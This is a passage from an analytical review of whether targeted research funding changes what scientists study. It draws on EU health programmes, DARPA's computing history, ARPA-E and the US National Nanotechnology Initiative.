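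RoRI does not conclude that targeted funding is ineffective. Funders use the label "targeted" for programmes with very different aims, and some funders may want to support an existing field without attracting new researchers to it. If one programme greatly changed what its grant holders studied and nine others didn't try to, the average change across all ten would be close to zero.

Comparing targeted grants with open ones could also hide an agenda's influence. Suppose a government publishes an agenda on climate adaptation, and researchers throughout the country start to work on it, some with targeted money and some with open grants. Both groups would shift their research by similar amounts, so the difference between them would be near zero even though the agenda had succeeded. The project set out to examine whether targeted programmes spill over into open ones and into national trends, which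 matters a great deal for assessing the influence of agendas, as opposed to that of individual grants.

### Health projects and the papers they produced

The European Union pays for much of its collaborative research through seven-year Framework Programmes. Researchers who want money for a collaborative health project have to answer a call on a topic the EU has chosen. Successive programmes put more emphasis on bringing research closer to patients and health systems. The EU also funds the European Research Council (ERC), which lets scientists choose their own topics and judges them on excellence alone.

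Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, examined whether the EU's projects had changed along with its aims. They classified 26,510 projects, including 1,008 from the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7) and 1,216 from its successor, Horizon 2020. For comparison, they used ERC grants in the life sciences and three kinds of NIH grant for large or collaborative projects. They divided the projects into two periods, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2021.

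They sorted health research into five levels: basic biomedical work on cells and mechanisms, the testing of treatments, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in populations, and health management and policy. They classified 100 project descriptions by hand, then trained a naive Bayes classifier to do the rest. It scores a text for each level by multiplying together how typical each of its words is of that level:

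score of a level = share of training examples at that level × P(word 1 | level) × P(word 2 | level) × …

The classifier gives a description a high score for policy if it has many words like "stakeholder" and "guideline", and a high score for basic biomedical work if it has many words like "cell" and "mechanism". It agreed with the experts on 82% of a random sample.

The project descriptions changed a lot between FP7 and Horizon 2020. FP7 projects were spread fairly evenly across the levels, except for a small share on population risk factors. In Horizon 2020, more than a third were on health management and policy, 30% were on diagnosis and screening, and fewer than 5% were basic biomedical. The move towards policy continued in a further 344 projects from the first years of Horizon Europe, the next programme. Over 80% of ERC projects were basic biomedical in both periods. The basic biomedical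 share of the NIH's program project grants, in which several teams pursue linked projects of their own choosing, fell only from 72% to 67%.

The publications changed less than the project descriptions. Basic biomedical papers dominated the output of FP7, and their share fell substantially in Horizon 2020. They were still a large part of Horizon 2020's output, although hardly any of its projects were described as mainly basic biomedical.

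Relabelling is an obvious possible explanation. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues describe grant proposals as strategic documents that researchers write to fit a funder's priorities. A laboratory group could describe its work as a step towards better screening, then publish the same kind of cell biology as before. Honest projects could also produce this pattern. A trial of a screening programme may need laboratory work to find a reliable marker, and the laboratory may publish several papers before the trial results appear. Coburn's interviewees also described projects changing course after the award. Coburn cites recent studies in which research in one area led to advances in another more than half the time.

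In *Navigating the Future of Health Research* (2026), a commentary on their own study, the team interpret the remaining biomedical papers as a good sign. They argue that the changes are "not merely rhetorical" and that strategic funding has embedded basic science in applied projects without displacing it. The data are compatible with this, but also with researchers continuing much the same work and describing it differently. Finding out which is more common would require comparing the same groups' work before and after they joined a project.

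The study compares programmes and does not follow individual researchers, so it cannot show whether anyone changed what they studied. The EU could have changed its portfolio simply by funding more health policy researchers and fewer cell biologists. This would still redirect public money, and possibly change the amount of research in each area.

Some of the gap may also come from the method. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues trained a separate classifier for publications and put its accuracy at about 95%. But they trained and tested it on papers that a researcher had picked because each clearly belonged to one level, so it is probably less accurate on ordinary papers. Project summaries and journal abstracts are also written differently. Applicants explain in a summary why patients or health services need the work, while the abstract of a laboratory paper usually gets to the experiment sooner.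 Both problems existed in FP7 as well as in Horizon 2020, so they better explain the difference between projects and papers at any one time than the difference in how much each changed.

### Why the results differ

The four studies measured different changes, against different comparison groups.

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Closeness to the call | Rejected applicants and non-applicants | All papers by the scientist |
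| Britain | Change from the scientist's earlier topics | Open-grant holders | Only the grant's papers for the grant period |
| Norway and Switzerland | Change in the researcher's topics | Open-grant holders | All papers, with the grant's papers also examined separately |
| EU health programmes | Level of health research | ERC and NIH programmes | Only papers linked to a grant |

Comparing targeted-grant winners with non-applicants should give the largest difference, because it includes any effects of applying and winning, plus any selection that the matching missed. In the United States, *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* found that funded scientists moved towards the grant's topic more than matched controls did, most of all under the energy agency ARPA-E. Comparing them with open-grant holders measures only the effect of who picked the topic. Open grants also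 pay for new projects, and in Britain the papers from open grants had an average similarity of just 0.66 to the scientist's earlier work. Much of the change after a targeted grant would therefore follow any grant.

The choice of papers can explain most of the apparent conflict between Britain and the other two countries with open-grant comparisons. The average British scores are 0.57 for the targeted grant and 0.66 for the open one. Suppose two scientists have these scores, the grant's papers make up a quarter of what each publishes in those years, and the rest has the same mix of topics as before. If the grant's papers are about as concentrated in a few topics as the earlier work was, the formula gives similarities of 0.97 and 0.98 for their whole output, which reduces the gap from 0.09 to less than 0.01. Researchers in all three countries could therefore have responded to targeted grants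 in the same way, and RoRI would still have found hardly any difference.

Which measure is better depends on what the funder wanted. If it needed a particular set of studies on water management, it can judge the grant by the resulting papers, and it doesn't matter much that the scientists also kept up their other work. A funder that hoped to build a lasting field should look at whole careers, where the evidence for targeted grants is weak.

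Researchers may also go back to old topics because the money for new ones stops. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues point out that EU researchers who win money through targeted calls are less likely to get further funding for the same topic, while NIH-funded researchers appear, from the agency's records, to have more opportunity to continue. None of the four studies compares scientists whose targeted funding ended with similar scientists whose funding continued, so we can't tell from them how often researchers return because they prefer the old topic and how often because they lack money for the new one.

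Publications also miss some of the intended results of targeted programmes, such as the patents, contracts and exchanges with people outside research that RoRI mentions. A project on health policy might change how hospitals screen patients but produce only a couple of papers, so it would count for less in these measures than a productive laboratory's side project. The British, Norwegian and Swiss studies also follow the scientist who led the grant. A doctoral student who trained on the project might work on its topic for the next thirty years, but those later papers would count only if that scientist was a co-author.

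## DARPA and ARPA-E programs

The US Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, and it became DARPA in 1972. In an ordinary grant competition, the funder has little say over the research once a panel has picked the winners. A DARPA program manager has much more control, and decides which problem to work on, looks for people who could work on it, chooses among their proposals and can end a project that falls behind. This control should make DARPA funding at least as likely as any other targeted funding to change what researchers do.

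The rules are clearest at ARPA-E, an energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), its program managers, called program directors, serve renewable three-year terms. They can recommend projects at their own discretion rather than by reviewers' scores, and it is their job to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. *People, Places & Things* (2026) reports that ARPA-E approves a program only if it could affect at least one quadrillion British thermal units of energy, about 1% of annual US use. The founding chief executive of ARIA, a British agency built on this model, was previously a program director at ARPA-E.

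A program director's agenda can amount to a criticism of the whole field. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (2025) describes one such agenda, behind fusion projects that received about $108 million. Fusion researchers were close to getting more energy out of a reaction than they put in, but the world's fusion programs aimed at scientific advances and were not on course to affect energy markets by mid-century. A panel of established fusion scientists might not have backed a program based on that criticism.

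Discretion also changes which proposals win. When a panel averages its scores, a proposal that half the reviewers love and half dislike tends to lose to one that everybody finds solid. Goldstein and Kearney found that ARPA-E's program directors tended to fund proposals that experts disagreed about more, and found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance. This probably helps scientists from other fields, whose proposals are more likely to divide reviewers.

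### Licklider's agenda

ARPA's computing research grew out of "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 essay by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). At the time, most people who used a computer handed in a job and came back later for the answer. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on problems together, and he hoped that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". In 1962 he became the first head of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), where he could spend government money on his own agenda, which few people who write research agendas get to do.

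*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the office and its later programs. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman worked from incomplete records and from interviews, many with people who had run the programs, so the book is a better guide to what managers intended than to how the research changed.

IPTO had a director, a few program managers and a small support staff. It could approve a proposal in weeks, sometimes days, and managers often agreed on a project with a researcher before receiving a proposal. One of its largest grants went to Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked on artificial intelligence and on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal, then apparently reviewed it without outside advice. He left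 ARPA in 1964 and later returned to MIT to direct the project.

Licklider's agenda clearly redirected funding. IPTO was a main source of funding for American computer research through most of the 1960s and 1970s, and his successors built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that the growth of AI research depended largely on public money, and that most of the federal share came from DARPA and other military agencies.

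It is harder to show that Licklider changed what individual researchers worked on. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled telling ARPA only in general terms what his group would do with the agency's money. Once the money came, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it". Ivan Sutherland had already done pioneering research on computer graphics when Licklider recruited him to promote the field.

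Licklider seems to have found people who already shared his agenda and given them enough money to do much more. A study of topic similarity might show that hardly any of them changed direction, even though their field grew enormously and they trained many of its later researchers. In the terms used earlier, this is selection, except that the funder did it deliberately.

The same approach could also have prevented other research. Most of IPTO's money went to a few institutions, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and the office usually hired its managers from among the people it funded. Roland and Shiman note the risk that the ideas of researchers with a different view of computing were never considered. Any loss of research would also be an effect of the agenda, but the unfunded work left historians little evidence.

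### The Mansfield Amendment

ARPA came under outside pressure in 1970, when Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the Defense Department's funding bill. Mansfield thought the Vietnam War showed that the department was out of control. As Roland and Shiman summarise the provision, the department was to do no basic research and to support only work that led directly to military applications. Congress repealed the provision the following year, but the department had already changed its policies and kept the changes.

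The amendment is a useful case of relabelling because IPTO suddenly had to find a military justification for research that it had been funding with few questions. Larry Roberts, who was at IPTO at the time, remembered that the office emphasised possible impact instead of theory in its submissions to Congress on AI. He also remembered that it took on more development work relative to research, to "get a mix such that we could defend it".

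In the first response, the agency did the relabelling rather than its grant holders, who could have carried on as before without seeing the new wording. In the second, the agency changed what it funded.

The budget figures suggest that the second response was large. At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of IPTO's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research. In the second half of the decade the shares were roughly reversed, and in the 1980 budget they were 42% and 58%. But these are the department's accounting categories, "research" and "exploratory development". An office under pressure to show practical results has a reason to classify borderline projects as exploratory development, so part of the shift could be relabelling.

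Much of the shift also came well after the amendment, under George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. Heilmeier asked six questions of every proposal, including what would count as success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. He recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people without asking questions. He sharply cut funding for speech research when it missed its targets. He also backed a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed for LISP, a programming language widely used in AI.

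Those decisions changed more than how researchers described their work, since a group that loses its grant has to stop or find other funding. Heilmeier's demands for applications affected AI researchers most, because they had less to show. Robert Kahn, who was working with Vinton Cerf on the protocols that became the basis of the Internet, could easily justify his projects because the military could already use them.

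On this evidence, the amendment at first changed how IPTO justified its research more than the research itself, and the bigger change came from a director who could refuse to sign. Even that change is hard to attribute to the Mansfield Amendment, because DARPA's whole budget fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976 and Congress was losing patience with the military for many other reasons. A firmer answer would require comparing papers by ARPA-funded computer scientists with papers by similar scientists on National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, from before 1970 to the end of the decade.

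### The 1983 plan for machine intelligence

Kahn became head of IPTO in 1979 and set out to restore its basic research. He wanted a large program in microelectronics, computer design and AI, whose applications would follow from whatever researchers discovered. Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in 1981, thought he could sell such a program to Congress only if it promised particular machines by particular dates. Kahn compared this to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

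The Strategic Computing plan of October 1983 tried to satisfy both men. It set out a ten-year program, with about $600 million for the first phase. Funding would start at $50 million a year and level out at $150 million. At the top of the plan were three applications. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, matches these to the three military services.

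| Application | Intended user | What it was supposed to do | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Drive itself 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, inspect a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it, but Carnegie Mellon continued with its own research vehicles |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a pilot in real time with navigation, tactics and the aircraft's systems | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
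| Battle management | Navy | Assess enemy forces, suggest strikes and simulate the results | The Navy got two working systems for planning and analysis |

The applications were supposed to advance the research by setting targets that existing technology could not meet. The planners estimated that the land vehicle would need an expert system (a program that reasons with if-then rules) with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 a second, so the target speed was roughly 100 times what researchers had.

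The services had not asked for these machines. In a draft from May 1983, the autonomous vehicle was to travel underwater. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither Kahn nor Cooper listened very carefully to what the military wanted. The Good Science Project attributes Cooper's success in Washington largely to his willingness to name applications. He also used Congress's fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project, although he had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind.

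The plan succeeded in raising money. Congress approved it within weeks, and spending came to almost exactly $1 billion over eleven years, according to records that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The money was added to DARPA's existing computing budget, so nobody had to give up a project to pay for it.

New money also made it easy for researchers to carry on as before. Most program managers saw the plan as a windfall that could expand work already under way, and they could get a share by presenting a field as serving the plan's goals. DARPA was supporting BBN's development of the Butterfly, a computer with many processors, before it became one of the program's projects. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the program was already a success because "We've got the money."

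Barry Leiner, who ran DARPA's research on computer networks, turned down money from the Strategic Computing program because he had enough funding already and worried that such a large program would attract attention. He also thought that the work he already planned to do would serve the program's goals. Some of the research that led to the Internet therefore advanced those goals without being part of the program, while other existing projects were moved into it. For both reasons, the amount DARPA spent under the program's name would be a poor measure of how much the plan changed research.

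First-year spending followed existing work more than the plan's headline goals. Microelectronics and shared research facilities received 53% of the $49.1 million because promising projects in those areas were already running. The three applications received 15% and AI 13%. Universities got 43% of the total, slightly less than industry.

Strategic Computing is also an imperfect test of the ARPA model, because managers lost some of their freedom just as it began. New procurement laws required more open competition and public notice of contracts, and limited contact between officials and possible bidders. Paul Losleben, who managed the chip research, said he had twice his old budget and accomplished less, because he could no longer work with researchers to shape the program. Lynn Conway, who had led the final rewrite of the plan, left in 1985, as did Kahn and Cooper.

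### What was left of the plan

Work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the 1983 goals, even though Heilmeier had cut speech research a few years earlier. Computer vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising, fell short of expectations. Nobody found a reliable way to turn camera data into a coherent picture of the surroundings, so the land vehicle could not do what the planners had promised.

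Researchers did much better with computers that split a problem among many processors. The best known was the Connection Machine, from the start-up Thinking Machines. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA's managers had stopped pursuing machine intelligence and were aiming for computing speed, under the name "high performance computing". Roland and Shiman describe the program as a source of money for the technology base, rather than the coordinated effort to achieve machine intelligence that Congress had funded.

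That verdict counts more against the plan than against the spending. A program to help plan military logistics is said to have contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA spent on AI under Strategic Computing. DARPA had an obvious interest in that claim being believed, and it doesn't show that the plan was necessary. Strategic Computing did produce useful research, though most of it wasn't what the agenda had described.

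The agenda also missed the most important change in computing at the time, the rise of the personal computer. Companies competing to sell these machines eventually paid for far more research than DARPA did, and they took the technology in directions Kahn had not foreseen. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, came closer to anticipating the change. In a 1984 review for the Defense Department, he recommended small but powerful computers, which the market was already improving, and worried about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

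Some researchers stayed with their topics after the program ended. Carnegie Mellon was still working on autonomous vehicles with the aerospace company Martin Marietta when Roland and Shiman finished their book, and MIT's speech group found commercial partners to replace DARPA's money. The start-ups were less successful. Two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, went back to their earlier niches, and Thinking Machines stopped making computers and turned to software.

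These cases are weak evidence of persistence. MIT and Carnegie Mellon had been among IPTO's favourite institutions since the 1960s, and their researchers might have continued with AI under almost any plan. Kahn mainly hoped to train and equip the next generation of computer scientists. Judging whether that happened would require following the graduate students who worked on the projects and comparing them with students elsewhere.

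### ARPA-E and the measured effect on scientists

In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended creating ARPA-E, an energy agency like DARPA, with $300 million in its first year, rising to $1 billion. Congress created the agency in 2007 but gave it no money until 2009, when $400 million of its $415 million came from the economic stimulus that followed the financial crisis. According to the National Academies, Congress appropriated about $2.3 billion from 2007 to 2017, about a quarter of the $9.4 billion in the original recommendation.

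ARPA-E has since grown, and Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, puts its total funding at more than $4.2 billion for over 1,700 projects. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to eliminate or shrink it, and Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress cut its appropriation by 24% to $350 million. Lowry (2026), in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, reports that in August 2026 the National Academies, which are not a neutral judge because they proposed the agency, urged Congress to fund it reliably.

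There is better evidence on whether ARPA-E changes what scientists study than on whether early DARPA did. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, a February 2026 working paper by David Popp, Myriam Gregoire-Zawilski, Lizhen Liang and Daniel Acuna, uses text analysis to compare the publications of scientists who had grants from the Department of Energy and the NSF with those of matched controls.

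The funded scientists moved further towards the grant's topic than the controls did, and the difference was largest under ARPA-E. It was smaller for the general calls of the NSF's traditional directorates, where scientists have more freedom to propose their own topics. Popp and colleagues take the ARPA-E result as a sign that an agency can attract new researchers to a field if it tries.

The finding favours targeted funding more than most of the European evidence does, probably in part because of the comparison group. The ranking of funders is more informative than the overall effect, because winning any grant should shift the research of NSF and ARPA-E scientists similarly, so something else must explain why ARPA-E's scientists shifted further.

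ARPA-E grantees may have moved further because they started further from their grant topics. Suppose we score similarity to the grant topic from 0 to 100. An NSF scientist who proposes a favourite subject might move from 60 to 65, while a chemist new to energy research might move from 25 to 40 with an ARPA-E grant. ARPA-E's effect would look three times as large, even if a scientist who started at 60 would have moved only 5 points under either agency. In that case ARPA-E's advantage would come from whom it recruits, and the NSF could not match it just by rewriting its calls if the same people kept applying.

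Several features of ARPA-E could help it recruit outsiders. Program directors can seek them out and can fund them when reviewers disagree. Applicants also start with a short concept paper, so a scientist from another field could gauge the agency's interest in an idea before spending weeks on a full proposal. For its opening call in 2009, ARPA-E received 3,700 concept papers, encouraged 334 full applications and funded 37 projects.

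Larger awards may also matter, as Myers's estimates for the NIH would suggest. ARPA-E's totals imply an average of about $2.5 million per project. At the odds of the first call, though, a concept paper was worth only about $25,000 in expected funding, and an invited full application about $280,000. The money alone is therefore a poor explanation for why so many people submitted concept papers, although it could well have persuaded them to submit full applications once the agency had encouraged them. That call was also unusual because it came during a recession and was open to companies as well as universities.

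ARPA-E's choice of scientists could produce the same pattern even if the agency changed no one's plans. A good program director looks for scientists who are just becoming interested in a problem, and matching on past papers misses that new interest. Licklider succeeded in finding people who already shared his aims, which suggests that selection is a serious possibility wherever managers choose people so freely.

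ARPA-E's files could help separate these explanations. The first call produced more than 3,300 concept papers that the agency did not encourage. If the academics who wrote them moved towards energy research about as much as the winners did, recruitment or selection would explain most of the winners' shift. If only the winners moved, that would suggest the money and its milestones caused the shift. Milestones might matter a lot, since researchers can't easily relabel an old project when a program director checks every few months whether, say, a new battery works.

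When the Sloan Foundation funded the project, it described two ways a field can respond to a new funding priority. Established researchers can switch to the new area, which speeds it up but takes them away from their old one, or early-career researchers can enter it without having a settled agenda to give up. Measures based on past publications detect the first response much better than the second. A student whose first paper is on solar cells has not changed direction, even though the agency may have hoped to attract such students.

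Companies can change direction too. Grist reports that the National Academies' 2026 review found a "crowding in" effect for about 40% of ARPA-E grants, meaning that other companies try to copy a technology after a start-up shows it can work. If that figure is right, much of ARPA-E's influence is on people who never received its money and may never publish a paper.

Popp and colleagues found movement after funding began, but this does not show that it lasted beyond the grants. ARPA-E is not designed to keep people in a field. Each program has a narrow scope and a limited life, and its director normally leaves after a few years. A scientist who wants to stay in the field after the program ends has to find a company or a longer-term funder. That may be easier in fusion than in an area that only one program director believed in, because the Department of Energy has a standing fusion research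 program, which jointly ran one of ARPA-E's programs.

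## The US National Nanotechnology Initiative

Some ARPA-E and DARPA spending also counts towards the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Bill Clinton announced in January 2000 to expand research on matter at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. More than thirty agencies take part, and *NNI at 20 years* puts the total public investment at about $40 billion by 2023. The initiative's effect on research is much harder to determine, because a lot of the work would have counted as nanotechnology whether or not it was new.

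Before 2000, nanotechnology researchers had no federal program of their own. According to Kulkarni's *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007), they relied on intermittent grants from existing programs at the NSF and the Department of Energy. In 1997 Mihail Roco, the NSF's adviser on nanotechnology, began bringing the agencies together, and a working group of officials developed a common plan. The planners wanted to double federal spending in the short term. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Clinton proposed raising it from $270 million in 2000 to $495 million in 2001. Kulkarni reports that Congress provided $465 million, then $600 million the next year, and that the budget had passed $1 billion by 2006.

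### Drexler's agenda and a definition by size

Eric Drexler set out the field's most ambitious agenda in a 1981 paper and a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) explains the idea. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by linking amino acids in a set order. Drexler proposed designing new proteins to serve as machine parts, then using those machines to build tougher ones that could work outside a cell's watery conditions. Eventually, such machines would make large products by placing each atom where the designer wanted it, a process Drexler called molecular manufacturing.

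Rip and Voß describe Drexler's vision as the only grand vision that nanotechnology had in the 1990s. His Foresight Institute promoted it at conferences, and the chemist Richard Smalley, who later became a prominent critic, acknowledged that it had inspired him.

The initiative's planners used similar language at first. One planning document described the essence of nanotechnology as working "at the molecular level, atom by atom" to create large structures. But once the initiative was running, it defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres.

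The first description is about a method that hardly anyone could use, and the second is mainly about size. A chemist who makes catalyst particles 20 nanometres wide by mixing solutions in a flask fits the second description without placing atoms individually. So does a materials scientist who adds ultrafine powders to a coating. Much of biology also happens at this scale, although biologists had not usually called it nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* adds that the field uses the unique properties of nanoscale substances, but most of the same work would still qualify.

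Works in Progress mentions two suspected motives for the change. Officials may have wanted to avoid Drexler's "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines overrun the planet, or people who worked on powders and nanotubes may have wanted a share of the money. The agencies also had their own reasons, since few laboratories could have spent $465 million on molecular manufacturing in 2001 and most agencies would have had nothing to contribute. A broad definition also suited the NSF's strategy. Gallo (2009) notes that the NSF had built its support among academics by funding more of them, paying for research centres on campuses and leading initiatives across several agencies.

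### How agencies decided what counted

The initiative has no central research budget. Each agency asks Congress for its own money and later reports how much went to nanotechnology. The National Academies' *National Nanotechnology Initiative Stakeholders*, part of a 2013 review, distinguishes three ways research came to be included.

| How the research came to count | Example | Do recipients know they are included? |
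|---|---|---|
| An agency funded work for another purpose and later counted the part that used nanotechnology | Projects at DARPA and ARPA-E | Generally not |
| One agency invited proposals on nanotechnology | The NSF's nanoscale science and engineering centres | Usually |
| Several agencies planned a nanotechnology program together | A laboratory for testing nanomaterials, run by the National Cancer Institute with two other agencies | Usually |

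Most of the nanotechnology spending that the Defense and Energy Departments reported was for work they had funded for other purposes. They had issued no nanotechnology calls for this work, and decided it was relevant to nanotechnology after they had committed the money.

Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on better batteries, and staff later find that projects worth $30 million use nanoscale particles in the electrodes, so they report $30 million of nanotechnology spending. The researchers may have adopted the particles because of the initiative or because they worked, or may have been using them since before the initiative began. The reported figure would be the same in each case, and it could rise from one year to the next even if the agency moved no money. In this example the agency relabels the projects, and the scientists may never hear about it.

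The National Academies interpret such spending more favourably, as a sign that nanotechnology was spreading through federal research. That may well be true, but it is evidence that nanotechnology was useful, not that the initiative redirected funding. Counting this spending also allows the same project to be credited to two agendas. For example, an ARPA-E battery grant may count as a success for both ARPA-E and the initiative.

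The rules for counting spending were also loose. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that agencies had no guidance on whether or how to split one project's funding between the initiative's categories. Agencies reported $1.85 billion for 2012, but generally did not say which people or projects had received it. The early budget increases are better evidence that funding was redirected where an agency spent them on dedicated calls for proposals and centres, as the NSF did.

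### Umbrella terms

Rip and Voß use nanotechnology as a main example of an "umbrella term", a label that covers many kinds of research and connects them to something policymakers care about. Scientists want money and some freedom in how they use it, while policymakers want to fund research they can defend as useful. Because the term is vague, both can adopt it without agreeing exactly on what it means.

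In the 1990s many scientists who worked at the nanoscale called their work materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, won the Nobel Prize in 1986 and described their work as surface science. People only later listed the prize as a milestone in nanotechnology.

Rip and Voß call the announcement of the US initiative a "clinching event" because it connected scientists who were making promises with policymakers who wanted them. Scientists then had a reason to use the term "nanotechnology" in proposals, and universities had a reason to put it in the names of their institutes. Other governments compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not fall behind. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, 142 of which were still publishing.

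An umbrella term such as "nanotechnology" can start to constrain scientists after it has attracted funding. Early nanotechnology funding was fairly indiscriminate and let scientists pursue their own interests, but by the late 2000s policymakers wanted results. In the Netherlands, a publicly funded consortium called NanoNed had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food, and faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research related to the risks of nanotechnology.

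Relabelling research at the start doesn't rule out redirection later. When scientists adopt a term to get money, they give policymakers a way to make demands of them. They can meet some of those demands with new wording too, but a requirement to spend a share of the budget on risk research is harder to meet that way than a requirement to mention energy.

Lo (2015), in *Selling science*, examined which ways of framing a project drew the most funding, using nano-related grants that the NSF awarded from 1976 to 2005. In a new field, presenting a project as close to the most popular topics makes it easy to recognise but also similar to other projects. Connecting it to several established fields widens its audience but can make it seem unfocused. Lo found that the best-funded projects balanced these considerations by being recognisable but distinctive, and broad but focused.

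These strategies had larger benefits and drawbacks for less experienced scientists, perhaps because reviewers had less of a record to judge them by. The strategies helped less as the field became accepted. This is consistent with Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013), which reported that fewer researchers were packaging their ideas to fit the "nano" prefix.

Lo's result shows that presentation and money were related, but it doesn't show how much was only presentation, because a project that seems to connect chemistry with medicine may really do so. The study also covers grants that the NSF awarded, so it provides little evidence of how unsuccessful applicants framed their work.

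### Did established researchers capture the money?

Carneiro, Diurba and colleagues (2022), in *Snowmass '21 Community Engagement Frontier 6*, a paper about how particle physicists lobby Congress, say that the initiative did not lead to a revolution in nanotechnology and that existing researchers captured the money to continue their own programs. This is their only example for the claim that targeted funding "often fails to achieve its goals", which they strengthen to "rarely results in major progress" in their summary. The example suits their proposal that Congress match each new targeted dollar with an untargeted one.

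Their only source for it is *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021), a book by J. Storrs Hall about why technological progress has slowed. *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a review of an earlier edition by The Roots of Progress, summarises Hall's argument that the new money set off a fight within universities. In his account, researchers in neighbouring fields renamed their work "nanotech" and then attacked Drexler's original vision, which lost its funding and credibility. Hall calls this the "Machiavelli Effect", after Machiavelli's remark that people who stand to lose from an innovation fight harder than those who might gain.

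WhoWhatWhy describes Hall as a former president of the Foresight Institute and a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. He therefore knew many of the people in the dispute, but he was also on the side that lost. The Roots of Progress and Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* both recommend the book and describe this episode, but neither mentions a count of grants or a comparison of anyone's research before and after 2000. The physicists' claim comes second-hand from one participant and is weak evidence about targeted funding in general.

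People on both sides of the argument saw relabelling, though. In Military.com's *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), Drexler complained that scientists were relabelling work they had done for decades. Mark Ratner, who had written an introductory book on nanotechnology, said researchers in chemistry, biology and materials science were using the name to dress up their research. These are opinions, but Ratner's is useful because it doesn't depend on Drexler's hopes for molecular manufacturing.

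*Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002), an early review of the initiative by the National Research Council, also found that much good nanoscale work was "evolutionary", meaning it extended known techniques to smaller sizes. The reviewers valued this work, but they blamed the shortage of bolder projects on funding panels that preferred proposals likely to succeed within the grant period, a problem that open competitions share.

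Established researchers almost certainly received most of the money, since few others could have used it so soon. That would be true of nearly any large program, so it is not enough to show capture. Capture means that researchers used the money for work they would have done anyway, perhaps without even doing more of it. An established chemist who used a grant to start work on nanotubes would not be an example, because the grant changed the chemist's research as the initiative intended.

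Testing this would require comparing winners of the NSF's nanotechnology calls with similar scientists on other NSF grants, in a study like Madsen and Nielsen's. The measure of research topic would have to ignore the word "nano".

### What happened to molecular manufacturing

Hall's claim about Drexler has more support. Rip and Voß report that once the "nanotechnology" label could bring in money, people began fighting over who could use it. It became common to dismiss molecular manufacturing as science fiction, and in 2003 Drexler and Smalley publicly debated whether it was feasible. Drexler tried unsuccessfully to reserve the idea of "real" nanotechnology for his own agenda.

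Drexler's agenda, molecular manufacturing, had helped to make nanotechnology famous, and politicians repeated his ideas. The New Atlantis quotes a Republican senator who compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture "atom by atom and molecule by molecule", and argues that Congress wanted at least some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing. Virtually all of it went to more ordinary nanoscale research.

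Drexler's rivals may not have prevented a breakthrough in molecular nanotechnology. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepts that the politics may have been as unscrupulous as Drexler's supporters say, but doubts that a lack of money explains the lack of experiments. Reviewers may have thought the idea wouldn't work. Few experimental groups were ready to apply for funding, and the field had no existing federal program to lose. A small reserved fund, with someone like a DARPA program manager choosing the experiments, would have been a fairly cheap way to find out whether the critics were right.

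### New centres and new collaborations

The initiative also paid for research centres and equipment, which are hard to dismiss as existing work under a new name. By 2002 the NSF had funded six nanoscale science and engineering centres. The National Research Council reports that some of them required graduate students to take courses outside their main field, and some supported only projects that brought together people from two disciplines. By 2013 there were 19 such centres, and the Energy Department had five nanoscale research centres. The National Academies' *From Research to Commercialization* found that most of the initiative's spending went to research, including shared facilities and equipment, and that this had sustained a varied research community across universities, industry and federal laboratories.

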